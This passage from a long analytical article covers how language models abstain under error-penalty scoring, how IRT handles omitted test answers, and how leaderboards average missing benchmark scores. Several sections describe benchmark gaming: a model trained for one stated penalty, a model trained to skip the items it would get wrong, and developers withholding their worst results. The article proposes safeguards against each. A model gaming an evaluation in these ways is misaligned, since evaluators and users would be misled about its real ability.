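At higher penalties, every unmitigated model did worse than a program that always abstains, which scores 0. The scores at L = 3 were −0.05 for Gemini, −0.31 for GPT-5, −0.17 for Grok and −0.20 for Opus. At L = 9 they were −1.50, −1.34, −1.19 and −1.01, in the same order. Kalai and colleagues report that abstention rose with the threshold in all cases but one, so the models did respond to the rule, but not enough. Gemini must have answered at least 17% of all questions wrongly to score −1.50 at L = 9, though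 it was told to abstain whenever it was less than 90% sure.

### Abstaining more without following the threshold

A model that abstains more under a stated rule may not be following the rule. Moon tested this on 12 checkpoints (versions saved at different stages of training) from four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. Each checkpoint answered 500 short factual questions under Kalai and colleagues' wording, with and without one extra line: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

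| Mean abstention rate | No threshold stated | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 75%, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it, although a higher threshold should raise abstention.

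Moon also tested four other open models, which abstained on between 38% and 66% of items with the extra line. Their abstention rose by at most 3.4 points, even though they had more room for an increase than a model already abstaining on 93% of items.

Other changes of wording mattered more than the threshold. At a 75% threshold, stating the rule as a points penalty gave 24% abstention, and two paraphrases gave 35% and 10%. A line that permitted the model to say "I don't know" but stated no threshold gave 55%. Two leaderboards could therefore use the same penalty and get very different answer rates from the same model, so they need to publish the exact prompt and use it for every entrant.

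Moon's second test checks whether a model's decisions on each item are consistent across thresholds. Suppose a model gives its answer a 60% chance of being right. It should answer when the threshold is 50% and decline when the threshold is 75% or 90%. As the threshold rises, the model should switch at most once, from answering to declining, whatever its probability is. If it declines an item at 50% and answers it at 75%, no fixed probability can explain both decisions.

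The average abstention rate can hide such reversals, because it stays the same if a model starts declining ten items and starts answering ten others. Moon compared decisions at five thresholds from 50% to 99%, without the extra line, and found that checkpoints made inconsistent decisions on 1.4% to 40.1% of items, with a mean of 13.5%. The final version of OLMo 3 was the least consistent, but it also abstained far more than the other three final models, so on abstention rate alone it would have seemed to follow the rule best.

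A reversal doesn't prove that the model ignored the rule. Reading a stricter threshold might change the model's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right, and some decisions may be close to random. Having no reversals doesn't prove much either, because a model that always answers or always abstains will have none. With the extra line, the checkpoints had reversals on only 2% of items on average, mostly because they declined to answer nearly everything.

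A model could fail to follow a threshold because it misjudges its own chance of being right. To test this, Moon showed each checkpoint one of its own answers, stated the probability that it was correct, gave the scoring rule and asked whether to submit the answer or abstain. On Moon's scale, 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037. Two larger models applied the rule better, with Qwen3-14B scoring 0.46 and Phi-4 scoring 0.31. But when these two had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only about three points.

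Moon's largest models have 32 billion parameters, and frontier models may not behave the same way. On 200 questions from a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, none of the four final checkpoints abstained detectably more at a 90% threshold than at 75%, whereas the frontier models Kalai and colleagues tested generally abstained more as the threshold rose.

### Frontier models under heavier penalties

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) got a more discouraging result from frontier models in *Honesty over Accuracy*. They told 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer, and explicitly allowed them to abstain. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), MedQA (medical exams) and GPQA. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of items and got more than 10% wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model with 10% wrong answers cannot average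 above −9 points per question.

One line in a prompt brought abstention to 91% in Moon's checkpoints, and stating a penalty of 1 improved all four scores in the SimpleQA study. Mohamadi and colleagues therefore seem to go too far when they conclude that prompts cannot override training that rewards any answer over none. The kind of question may explain some of the difference. A model has little basis for answering a question about an obscure date it has never seen, but working through a medical case gives it an argument for its answer, and it may be confident in that answer even when it's wrong. Nobody has tested this by running the same models on both kinds of question with the same prompt.

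Other researchers have asked whether models act on the confidence they express in words. Moon cites Wang and colleagues (2026), who found that models abstained at nearly the same rate whatever the stated penalty, and that applying a cutoff afterwards to the models' stated confidence improved their scores. Moon also cites Kumaran and colleagues (2026), who found that large models abstained more as the threshold rose but followed it poorly. In their study, GPT-4o declined 47% of items when told to answer if it was more than 10% sure.

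Moon's checkpoints had a similar mismatch. At the 75% threshold, the final OLMo 3 declined 65% of items despite reporting, in a separate exchange, more than 75% confidence in its answer. The final SmolLM3 did the opposite at the 90% threshold, answering 34% of items despite having reported less than 90% confidence. An evaluator can't use a model's reported confidence to predict when it will abstain.

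### Training a model for one penalty or for all of them

Mohamadi and colleagues build the penalty into training. Reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers usually rewards only accuracy, but their method, Reinforced Hesitation, also subtracts a penalty, L, for each wrong answer. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on hard problems from MATH, training a separate copy for each value of L. Raising L from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% of items and raised accuracy on attempted items from 88.6% to 95.8%, while abstention rose from almost nothing to 34%. Too large a penalty can teach a model to abstain on everything, as a smaller model trained with L = 20 did on logic puzzles.

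Each of these copies has a fixed level of caution. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model that was given the penalty in its prompt, with values from 0 to 10. Its abstention rate rose with the penalty, but only by 8 percentage points across that range, compared with 34 for the separate copies. A model trained at the average penalty of 3.6, and never given any other penalty, did slightly better.

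If a leaderboard states only one penalty, a developer can train a copy of a model for that penalty and enter it. The copy will score well even if it can't adjust to other penalties. The evaluator can guard against this by testing the same weights at several penalties and choosing some of those penalties after the developer has submitted the model.

Moon's training experiment shows why models should also be tested at thresholds they weren't trained on. Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 on prompts that stated thresholds of 50% and 90%, with targets based on how likely each answer was to be right. The model answered 31% of items at a threshold of 50% but only 17% at 30%, which it hadn't seen in training. It should have answered more at 30%, because that threshold is looser. Training on four thresholds largely fixed the ordering. The answer rate fell from 64% to 27% to 5% as the threshold rose from 30%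 to 50% to 75%, and inconsistent decisions dropped from 14.6% of items to 0.1%.

Even so, the new behaviour was fragile. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, the version trained on four thresholds answered 93% of items at the 75% threshold, up from about 5%. An evaluator who tested only the wording used in training would have missed this. The experiment covers one small model and one training recipe. Qwen2.5-7B did better in a single run, scoring higher than it would have by always abstaining at a threshold not used in its training.

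### Applying the threshold outside the model

A developer can also take the decision about whether to submit an answer away from the model. In Moon's version, the model always answers and is then prompted a second time to judge whether its answer is correct. The probability it assigns to "True" becomes a confidence score. The developer uses questions with known answers to convert that score into an estimated chance of being right, and a few lines of code submit the answer only if the estimate is above t.

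Under this external method, a stricter threshold can never increase the answer rate. The 12 checkpoints answered an average of 46% of items at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. With the prompt that included the "I abstain" line, the average was between 7% and 9% at every threshold. The external method scored clearly higher than the prompt at 50%, but at 75% the difference was too small to tell which was better.

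Those results depend on calibration questions drawn from the benchmark itself, which a developer should not have. Moon also calibrated the method on TriviaQA and tested it on PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects. At the 75% threshold, it answered 29% of items and scored lower than it would have by always abstaining. Calibrating on PopQA and testing on TriviaQA made it too cautious instead. With no calibration, it scored lower than always abstaining at the 75% threshold even on the original mix of questions.

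Leaderboard operators can reasonably accept entries that use an external threshold, since users could run the same code. But they should list each entry as a model plus a filter, and ask the developer which questions they used to calibrate the threshold. Otherwise, two models' scores may differ because only one developer added a filter.

### What to publish beside a penalised score

A penalised score combines how often a model answers with how often it is right when it does. For a penalty matched to the threshold t,

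score = answer rate × (accuracy on attempted items − t) / (1 − t).

The score is therefore positive only if accuracy on attempted items is above t. Very different models can get the same score. At t = 0.5, a model that answers 10% of items with 90% accuracy scores 0.08, and so does one that answers 80% of items with 55% accuracy, though the first is wrong on 1% of all items and the second on 36%. Publishing the answer rate and the accuracy on attempted items lets readers tell them apart.

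To show how a model responds to the threshold, the evaluator needs to run the same items at three or more thresholds and publish the answer rate at each, along with the share of items the model declined at a lower threshold but answered at a higher one. Random sampling can also cause these reversals, so it helps to run one threshold several times. When Moon sampled five replies per item from the final OLMo 3 at a single threshold, all five agreed on whether to answer for only 45% of items. Reversals between thresholds count against a model only to the extent that they exceed the rate that random sampling alone produces.

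Finally, a leaderboard should publish how often its grader misidentifies abstentions, because these errors affect scores more as L rises. Suppose a model gets 30% of items wrong and the grader mistakes 5% of those wrong answers for abstentions. The score rises by 0.3 × 0.05 × L, which is 0.015 points at L = 1 and 0.135 at L = 9. The increase at L = 9 is almost as large as the gap between GPT-5 and Grok 4 at the same L in the SimpleQA study.

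Moon tested three graders on 240 randomly chosen replies, comparing their output with human labels that a second AI rater helped to settle. Two language models agreed with the labels on 97.1% and 95.4% of replies. A simple program that searched the first sentence for phrases such as "I don't know" agreed on 83.8%. In many replies, models abstain without saying so directly, and for three of the four model families, nearly all abstentions under the original wording were of this kind. For the final OLMo 3 at the 75% threshold, identifying abstentions with the phrase search instead of the main language-model grader lowered the score by 0.27.

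Evaluators need to count cut-off replies separately. Moon also ran an earlier SmolLM3 checkpoint from the middle of training, and 99% of its replies at the 75% threshold hit the length limit. The grader counted many of these unfinished replies as abstentions, so the checkpoint scored +0.16, while all 12 checkpoints in the main study scored below zero.

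## Estimating ability when items are skipped

A score with an error penalty depends both on what a model knows and on how readily it abstains. An evaluator who wants to measure knowledge alone has to decide what to infer from a skipped item. Educational testers have argued for half a century about how to interpret questions that pupils leave blank. They mostly use item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the test-taker's ability and the item's difficulty.

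### The Rasch and two-parameter models

The simplest IRT model is the Rasch model, after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It gives the probability of a correct answer as

P(correct) = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty, on the same scale. When the two are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. It rises to 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty, and to 88% when ability is two units above.

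The two-parameter model adds a discrimination, a, for each item:

P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b)).

An item with a large *a* separates test-takers sharply. If *a* is 2, a test-taker one unit above the item's difficulty has an 88% chance of answering correctly, and a test-taker one unit below has a 12% chance. If *a* is 0.5, the chances are 62% and 38%. A three-parameter version also sets a minimum chance of success to allow for guessing. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) fits all three versions to language models' answers, coded only as right or wrong.

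Adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the scale has no natural zero. Statisticians usually set the average ability to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. To estimate one test-taker's ability, they look for the θ that makes the observed answers most probable. In the Rasch model, this is the θ at which the expected number of correct answers equals the actual number. If n items all have difficulty 0 and the test-taker gets s of them right,

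θ = ln(s/(n − s)).

IRT can adjust for which items a model attempted. Suppose a model attempts six items and gets five right. Its estimated ability is 0.61 if the items have difficulty −1 and 2.61 if they have difficulty +1, although its accuracy is 83% either way. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) tested this adjustment on data where missing results depended heavily on item difficulty. With only 30% of results present, the two-parameter IRT model's ranking still correlated above 0.95 with the true ranking, as long as each system had results on at least two items and each item had results from at least three systems.

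The adjustment works there because other systems' answers show how hard the missing items are. It can't help when a model skips items based on signs that its own answer is wrong. Among equally hard items, such a model may answer the ones it can get right and skip the rest, and the item difficulties wouldn't show this.

### Four treatments of an omission

Suppose a test-taker sees ten multiple-choice items, each with four options and a difficulty of 0. The test-taker gets five right and one wrong, and skips four. The estimated ability depends on how the tester treats the four skipped items.

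The tester can count skipped items as wrong. That makes five correct out of ten, so θ = ln(5/5) = 0. PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds, and TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science, do this when a pupil skips an item and then answers a later one, according to *Missing Data in IRT & Psychometrics* (Dai, 2025). Lord objected in *Estimation of Latent Ability and Item Parameters when there are Omitted Responses* (1974) that omissions can't properly count as wrong. Under an IRT model, every test-taker has some chance of getting any item right, and an automatic zero contradicts this.

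The tester can also treat the skipped items as if they had never been on the test. That leaves five correct out of six, so θ = ln(5/1) = 1.61. PISA does this with items at the end of a section that the pupil never reached.

Lord's own method gives each omission the score a blind guess would earn on average. With four options, each skip earns a quarter of a point, so the total is six out of ten and θ = ln(6/4) = 0.41. The American national assessment, NAEP, uses this rule for multiple-choice items. For written answers, where a blind guess would almost never succeed, NAEP gives an omission the lowest mark.

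Each treatment makes an implicit guess about how many of the skipped items the test-taker would have got right.

| Treatment of the four skips | Implied number right out of four | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Quarter credit | 1 | 0.41 |
| Ignored | 3.3 | 1.61 |
| Upper limit, if all four would have been right | 4 | 2.20 |

Ignoring the skips gives an estimate much closer to the upper limit than it might seem, because it assumes the test-taker would have done as well on the skipped items as on the others. With only six answers, the estimate of 1.61 has a standard error of about 1.1, so a real test needs many more items.

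Quarter credit is sound if test-takers skip an item only when they can do no better than guess at random. A cautious test-taker who also skips items they have a 60% chance of getting right receives too little credit.

The fourth treatment uses the omissions as evidence about a second trait. Holman and Glas proposed it in 2005. Each test-taker has an ability, θ, and a response propensity, ξ, which is a general tendency to answer. The probability of answering an item is

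P(answers) = σ(ξ − β),

where β is higher for items that people tend to skip. The statistician fits this equation and the ability model together and estimates how θ and ξ correlate across the whole group. Omissions then affect the ability estimate only indirectly. Four skips suggest a low ξ, and if people with a low ξ usually have a low θ, the ability estimate falls. If the two traits are uncorrelated, the result is the same as ignoring the omissions. The ten-item example has no single answer under this treatment, because the correlation has to come from other test-takers.

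*Modeling Omitted and Not-Reached Items in IRT Models* (Rose, von Davier and Nagengast, 2016) extends the approach to items that test-takers never reach. These need different handling because they are missed in a row. A pupil who runs out of time at item 18 also misses items 19 and 20, so the three missing answers aren't separate decisions.

### When omission depends on the unseen answer

The two-trait model has a restrictive assumption. Once ξ is known, the chance of skipping an item can't depend on whether the answer would have been right. But people often skip a question precisely because they can't do it. Mislevy and Wu (1996), in *Missing Responses and IRT Ability Estimation*, worked out when testers can safely ignore omissions and how to model them when they can't. The model that now bears their names adds one term:

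P(answers) = σ(ξ − β − δX),

where X is 1 if the answer would be right and 0 if it would be wrong. A negative δ means that test-takers are more likely to respond when they would be right.

*On the Treatment of Missing Item Responses in Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data* (Robitzsch, 2021) shows that this model includes two of the older treatments as special cases. If δ is 0, X drops out, leaving the two-trait model. If δ is very negative, such as −10, test-takers almost always respond when they would be right. An omission then almost always means the test-taker would have been wrong, so it is correct to count omissions as wrong.

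The ten-item example shows how this works. Let p be the chance of getting an item right, s₁ the chance of skipping an item the test-taker would get right, and s₀ the chance of skipping one the test-taker would get wrong. The probability of a skip is then ps₁ + (1 − p)s₀. With five right, one wrong and four skipped, the best estimate of p is the value that maximises

p⁵ (1 − p) [ps₁ + (1 − p)s₀]⁴.

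If s₁ and s₀ are equal, the bracket is constant, the maximum is at p = 5/6 and estimated ability is 1.61. If s₁ is 0, the expression is proportional to p⁵(1 − p)⁵, the maximum is at p = 1/2 and estimated ability is 0. Between these cases, a test-taker who skips half the items they would get wrong has an estimated ability of 0.24 if they also skip 7% of the items they would get right, and 1.40 if they skip 38% of them. So the estimate depends heavily on the ratio of s₁ to s₀, which nobody can observe directly in a school exam.

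### Simulations and the PISA results

In *Performance of Missing Data Approaches Under Nonignorable Missing Data Conditions*, Pohl and Becker (2020) simulated 3,000 test-takers and 32 items under the Rasch model. They deleted answers by various mechanisms and compared three ways of treating the missing answers. The table gives the error in average ability when about 30% of answers were missing. The standard deviation of ability was about 1, so an error of 0.93 is very large.

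| What determines whether an answer is missing | Counted as wrong | Ignored | Two-trait model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance alone | −0.74 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| The answer: 15% of right and 45% of wrong ones missing | −0.38 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| The answer: only wrong ones missing | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Response propensity alone | −0.93 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Both, with a moderate effect of the answer | −0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 |

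None of the three methods for handling omissions was unbiased in every condition. All three failed when test-takers skipped some questions they would have answered correctly but more often skipped ones they would have answered incorrectly. The two-trait model was only slightly better than ignoring the omissions, even when the omissions clearly carried information about ability.

A tester can't choose the right treatment just by comparing the results. The gap between counting omissions as wrong and ignoring them was 0.96 both when only wrong answers went missing and when response propensity alone determined the omissions. Counting omissions as wrong was right in the first case but badly wrong in the second. Pohl and Becker also found that the two-trait model fitted both sets of data about equally well.

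Pohl and Becker then reanalysed Italian results from PISA 2012, covering 2,616 students and 22 mathematics items, with 11.7% of responses omitted. Estimated average ability was −0.05 when omissions were counted as wrong, 0.17 when they were ignored and 0.15 under the two-trait model. Weaker students omitted more items, but Pohl and Becker say they can't tell from the data which mechanism was responsible.

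Robitzsch compared 19 ways of handling missing responses, using PISA 2018 mathematics results from 167,092 students in 45 countries. On average, 8.4% of responses were missing, with country rates ranging from 1.2% in Malaysia to 18.8% in Bosnia and Herzegovina. Students left 12.3% of written-answer items blank but only 2.3% of multiple-choice items.

Counting omissions as wrong fitted the data better than the two-trait model in 35 of the 45 countries. A version of the Mislevy-Wu model fitted best in 44. Its median δ was −2.61 for written answers and −0.48 for multiple choice. At these values, a student who skips half the items they would get wrong also skips about 7% of the written items and 38% of the multiple-choice items they would get right. The skip rates in the ten-item example come from these figures. Skipping a written question in PISA is therefore good evidence of not knowing the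 answer, and much stronger evidence than skipping a multiple-choice question.

The choice of treatment moved some countries several places. The scale has an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100 across all students.

| Country | Missing responses | Counted as wrong | Ignored | Two-trait model | Mislevy-Wu model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 5.8% | 505.2 | 499.9 | 500.7 | 505.1 |
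| Italy | 12.4% | 492.0 | 494.7 | 494.4 | 490.1 |
| Sweden | 12.7% | 491.8 | 501.3 | 501.1 | 497.9 |

Ireland's rank varied from 15th to 23rd across the treatments of missing responses that Robitzsch reported in detail. Its students skipped less than average, so ignoring omissions helped their competitors more. Sweden gained 9.5 points when omissions were ignored, several times the typical standard error of 2.2. Nearly half of its missing responses were on items that students hadn't reached. Countries' ranks moved by 2.4 places on average, and six countries didn't move at all. Robitzsch (2020) had earlier found significant changes in country rankings for PIRLS 2011, an international reading test, in *About Still Nonignorable Consequences of (Partially) Ignoring Missing Item Responses*.

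Robitzsch's comparison can separate the mechanisms better than Pohl and Becker's check because it fits competing models to the same data. But the estimate of δ still relies on assumptions about how ability and response propensity are distributed, and nobody knows how the students would have answered the items they skipped. Pohl and Becker think δ usually has to be assumed in advance, which makes the Mislevy-Wu model useful for what-if analysis but not for identifying the mechanism.

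### The dispute over strategic skipping

Supporters of the two-trait model think that current rankings mix ability with test-taking style. A cautious student who skips items they could have got right scores lower than an equally able student who attempts everything. Steffi Pohl, Esther Ulitzsch and Matthias von Davier made this case in *Science* in 2021. According to Freie Universität Berlin's *Knowledge Alone Is Not Enough* (2021), they would use computer logs to separate accuracy, speed and the tendency to respond, and then combine all three in a composite score. Students in some countries work carefully and answer fewer questions, while those in others answer quickly and make more mistakes, so the ranking depends on how much weight each aspect gets.

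Robitzsch's main objection is that countries could manipulate the results by telling students to omit items they don't know. Frey, Spoden and colleagues raise the same problem with ignoring omissions in *Response Time-based Treatment of Omitted Responses in Computer-based Testing*. Ignoring omissions rewards test-takers for answering only a few easy questions, as does scoring them by their accuracy on attempted items.

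How much a test-taker gains by skipping items depends on how the tester scores omissions. In the ten-item example, suppose a test-taker would get five right and five wrong if they answered everything, for an estimated ability of 0. Skipping four of the five items they would get wrong raises the estimate to 1.61 if the tester ignores omissions and to 0.41 if omissions get quarter credit. The estimate stays at 0 if omissions count as wrong.

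The two-trait model offers some protection in principle, because skipping lowers the estimate of ξ, which can lower the estimate of θ. But the protection may be very weak. When Pohl and Becker's simulated test-takers skipped only the items they would have got wrong, the model reduced the error from 0.96 to 0.93. All the test-takers followed the same rule, so the simulation doesn't show what would happen if only one did. The result is still a serious problem for anyone who proposes the model as a defence against strategic skipping.

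Some testers use response times to tell deliberate omissions from accidental ones. PIAAC, the OECD's survey of adult skills, treats a skipped item as never administered if the person spent less than five seconds on it, and as wrong otherwise. Frey and colleagues replaced the five-second rule with a statistical test for each item. Using data from 766 students, they got thresholds of 18 to 58 seconds and counted 61% of omissions as wrong. Robitzsch points out that students could learn to skip quickly.

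Both sides have a point, but about different test-takers. Counting omissions as wrong can be unfair to cautious people when nobody has a reason to game the test. When test-takers know the scoring rule and have a lot at stake, ignoring omissions or relying on the two-trait model rewards them for skipping questions they would probably get wrong. The second case applies to AI developers, who can train a model to skip its likely errors far more reliably than a ministry can coach its pupils to.

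### Forcing AI models to answer

No AI leaderboard or test of capabilities from 2025 or 2026 appears to use the Holman-Glas or Mislevy-Wu model. The nearest published example, *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (Wachter, Radloff and colleagues, 2025), measures political bias. Wachter and colleagues first fit a two-parameter IRT model to whether a language model refuses a political question, then fit a second IRT model to the opinions in the answers. The equations resemble those used in educational testing, but Wachter and colleagues treat refusal as a sign of the same underlying bias, without a separate response propensity. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) resembles Lord's method in allowing responses between 0 and 1, but these fractions come from the probabilities that a language model gives to its answers, not from omissions.

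AI evaluators may not need these statistical models, because they can give an AI system the skipped item again, with no option to abstain, and see what it would have answered. If the system's weights are fixed and it has no memory of the first run, the first attempt doesn't affect the second. School examiners can't rely on a repeat like this, because having already seen the question may change a pupil's answer.

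The few studies that have tried this give very different results. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to reply "unknown" when the documents it was given didn't contain the answer. When forced to answer the items it had declined, it got 10.9% right, compared with 53.8% on the items it had chosen to answer. Counting its abstentions as wrong would therefore underestimate its ability slightly, while ignoring them would overestimate it by a lot.

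Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, found that models knew many more of the answers they withheld. They gave three small commercial models true-or-false logic problems, with and without "Unknown" as a third option. Adding the option led the models to abstain on 34.5% of items and lowered accuracy by 19.8 percentage points. When the models had to answer the items they had skipped, they got about 66% right. Blind guessing would give 50%, so if the models either knew an answer or guessed blindly, they knew about a third of the answers they had withheld.

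These averages also give a rough estimate of what PISA can't measure. Without the extra option, the models got about 79% of items right. Combined with the abstention rate and the 66%, this implies they skipped about 29% of the items they would have got right and 57% of those they would have got wrong. If all the models had the same response propensity, δ would be about −1.2, between Robitzsch's medians for multiple choice and written answers. It would be incorrect either to count the skips as wrong or to ignore them.

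The same experiments give reason not to treat response propensity as a fixed trait of an AI model. On ordinary multiple-choice benchmarks, models abstained only 0.2% to 7.4% of the time when "Unknown" was added as an option. On the true-or-false problems, they chose a meaningless third option, such as "Cerulean", nearly as often as they chose "Unknown". A ξ estimated with one question format could therefore be badly wrong for another.

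The link between ability and abstention may also vary by topic. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tests whether models decline questions that have no proper answer. More accurate models were better at declining mathematics problems with missing information, but worse at declining questions about events after their training data ended. The two-trait model has a single correlation between ability and response propensity, so it would average over such differences.

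Even the ability part of these models fits AI systems poorly. *JE-IRT* (2025) fitted the two-parameter model to a large set of language models' answers and found many items with a discrimination near or below zero, meaning that abler language models did no better on them, or did worse. On other items, some weaker language models succeeded where stronger ones failed. A single θ based on the answered items therefore unreliably predicts performance on the skipped ones, which is another reason to observe the skipped answers directly.

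An evaluator can run every item twice, once with abstention allowed and once without. The evaluator estimates ability from the forced run and uses the free run to see how the model behaves when it has a choice. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) used a similar design to study how models decide to abstain, asking the same 1,000 questions again with an option to abstain. The forced run should include all the items, not only the skipped ones, because the new prompt might also change answers the model had already given. For multiple-choice items, the evaluator can use the three-parameter item response model to allow for lucky guesses.

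Requiring an answer to every item also removes the incentive to skip strategically, at least in the ability estimate. In the ten-item example, the evaluator would see the model's answers to the four skipped items. If two were right, the ability estimate would be ln(7/3) = 0.85, regardless of which items the developer had trained the model to skip. The developer could raise the estimate only by making the model know more or guess better.

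The method can't recover an item that a provider's filter blocks, because no change to the instructions will reliably get an answer past the filter. If a filter had caused the four gaps in the example, the evaluator could say only that the model's estimated ability on the full test would be between 0 and 2.20.

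## Averaging when whole benchmarks are missing

An evaluator can give a model a skipped item again and require an answer, but recovering a missing benchmark score means running the whole benchmark, which often nobody will pay for. Leaderboards still commonly combine results by taking a mean, as Himmi and colleagues note, so the operator needs a rule for averaging a model's results when some scores are missing.

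### Filling B's missing image score

In the four-model example from the first section, B withholds its image score and the other three models report 50, 35 and 60. Each simple rule amounts to giving B an image score and averaging all four numbers. The blend in the table is halfway between the image benchmark's median and B's mean over the benchmarks it reports.

| Rule | Image score given to B | B's overall score | B's place |
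|---|---|---|---|
| Renormalised average | 70 | 70 | 1st |
| Half-and-half blend | 60 | 67.5 | 1st |
| Median of reported scores | 50 | 65 | 2nd |
| Lowest reported score | 35 | 61.25 | 2nd |
| Zero | 0 | 52.5 | 2nd |
| *True score* | *30* | *60* | *2nd* |

The error in a model's overall score is

Σ wⱼ(vⱼ − xⱼ),

where the sum runs over the missing benchmarks, wⱼ is a benchmark's weight, vⱼ the fill value and xⱼ the true score. For B the weight is 1/4, so the blend gives (60 − 30)/4, or 7.5 points too many. Zero gives 7.5 points too few. Only the blend changes the order, because A is 6.5 points above B's true score and C is 10 points below it.

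A renormalised average of B's three reported scores gives the same result as putting their mean, 70, in the empty image cell. A score of 70 would be 10 points above the highest reported image score.

The ranking software beam stops with an error by default when a method has no score at all on some metric. The user must then choose between a renormalised average, the worst possible score and the mean of the other methods' scores. beam's *Missing data in benchmark scores* reasonably argues that only the person running the benchmark knows why the value is missing. But if a method has run on eight of ten datasets, beam averages over those eight without requiring a choice, and its developers don't count this as filling in missing scores. With an ordinary mean, the result is the same as crediting the method with its own average on the two datasets where it may have crashed.

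### Innocent gaps and withheld scores

B is only one case, and it suits some rules better than others. A fairer check is to take the true scores of all four models, delete one of the 16 cells, apply a rule, and compare the affected model's overall score with its true mean. Repeating this for every cell shows how each rule performs when gaps are random. Deleting only each model's lowest score, one model at a time, shows how the rules perform when a single developer withholds its worst result.

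| Rule | Random gap: average error | Random gap: average size of error | Lowest score withheld: average error | Lowest score withheld: average size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renormalised average | 0.0 | 3.3 | +5.9 | 5.9 |
| Half-and-half blend | +0.1 | 3.2 | +4.2 | 4.2 |
| Median | +0.3 | 4.5 | +2.5 | 4.4 |
| Lowest reported score | −3.2 | 4.3 | −0.6 | 2.5 |
| Zero | −14.1 | 14.1 | −9.7 | 9.7 |

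The sizes of the errors depend on the invented scores, but some of the pattern is general. The bias formula in the first section implies that a renormalised average has no systematic error when results are missing at random, but is too high when a model leaves out its worst result. Scoring a missing result as zero makes the average too low in both cases, unless the model would have scored zero.

Filling random gaps with the median gives a small average error, but it lowers the score of A, the strongest model, by an average of 4.1 points and raises C's by 3.8. Using a benchmark's typical score pulls every model towards the middle of the table, so it is least accurate for the top models, which readers care about most. The blend takes half its value from the model's own results, which reduces this error but makes B's score too high.

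Some evidence from real score tables suggests that a benchmark's average is a reasonable guess for a missing score. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) tested predictions of hidden scores on two sparse public tables of scores. Kernel ridge regression, a standard prediction method, had an error close to that of predicting each benchmark's mean, though a newer method did better. All the scores hidden for the test had been published, so it can't show how well any of these methods would predict a withheld score.

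Filling in the lowest reported score does best in the withholding test, largely because the example has only four models. On a leaderboard with hundreds of entries, the lowest score may come from a tiny or broken model, and filling it in is then much like filling in zero.

Fill values based on other models' results also depend on which results their developers publish. If C's developer also withheld its image score of 35, the lowest reported score would rise to 50, and B's overall score under that rule would rise from 61.25 to 65. Under the median rule, B's overall score would rise from 65 to 66.25, a quarter of a point behind A.

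These problems get worse as coverage falls. In the filtered table from Zeng and Papailiopoulos, more than three-quarters of the numbers averaged would be fill values. If missing scores were filled with zeros, the ranking would mostly measure coverage. For example, a model that averages 90 on 23% of the benchmarks would score about 21, below the 24 of a model that averages 40 on 60% of them.

### Ranking without filling

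The operator can refuse to rank any model with a missing score, which statisticians call complete-case analysis. In the example, this removes B and leaves the ranking A, C, D. Every score shown is right, whatever the reason B's score is missing, and the three models are in the correct order. But the ranking omits the second-best model, so a reader may think C is second-best.

On public data the cost is severe. Zeng and Papailiopoulos looked for the largest groups of models in their table that had a score on every benchmark in some set. Here is what they found:

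| Benchmarks in the set | Models with a score on all of them |
|---|---|
| 4 | 42 |
| 7 | 11 |
| 10 | 7 |
| 13 | 6 |

A complete-case ranking can cover half of the 84 models on a few tests, or a few models on a tenth of the tests. It works well only if someone has deliberately tried to score every model on every test.

A less drastic approach is to compare each pair of models on the benchmarks both report. On coding, maths and knowledge, A leads B by 72 to 70. The order is right, but A's true lead is 6.5 points, and the comparison hides B's weakness with images. The error is larger when B is compared with D, the best image model. B leads D by 25 points (70 to 45) on the benchmarks they share, but its true lead is 11.25 points.

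Unlike a renormalised average, pairwise comparison uses the same benchmarks for both models, so neither gains from having results only on easy ones. If results are missing at random, the difference on shared benchmarks is right on average, though it can be very noisy when two models share only a few. If one developer withholds its worst results, the comparison favours that developer's model, as it did with B.

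Pairwise results also don't always produce a consistent ranking. Suppose X beats Y on the only benchmark they share, Y beats Z on a second and Z beats X on a third. No ranking of the three then agrees with all the comparisons. The operator has to decide how to reconcile them, and whether to count wins or average the margins. Counting wins treats a half-point lead the same as a 30-point lead.

### BenchLM's changes of rule

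BenchLM, a website that ranks language models, had this problem with two models from the same developer. It reported in July 2026 that its ranking had placed Qwen3.7 Max below Qwen3.7 Plus, although Max scored better on 27 of the 32 benchmarks they shared.

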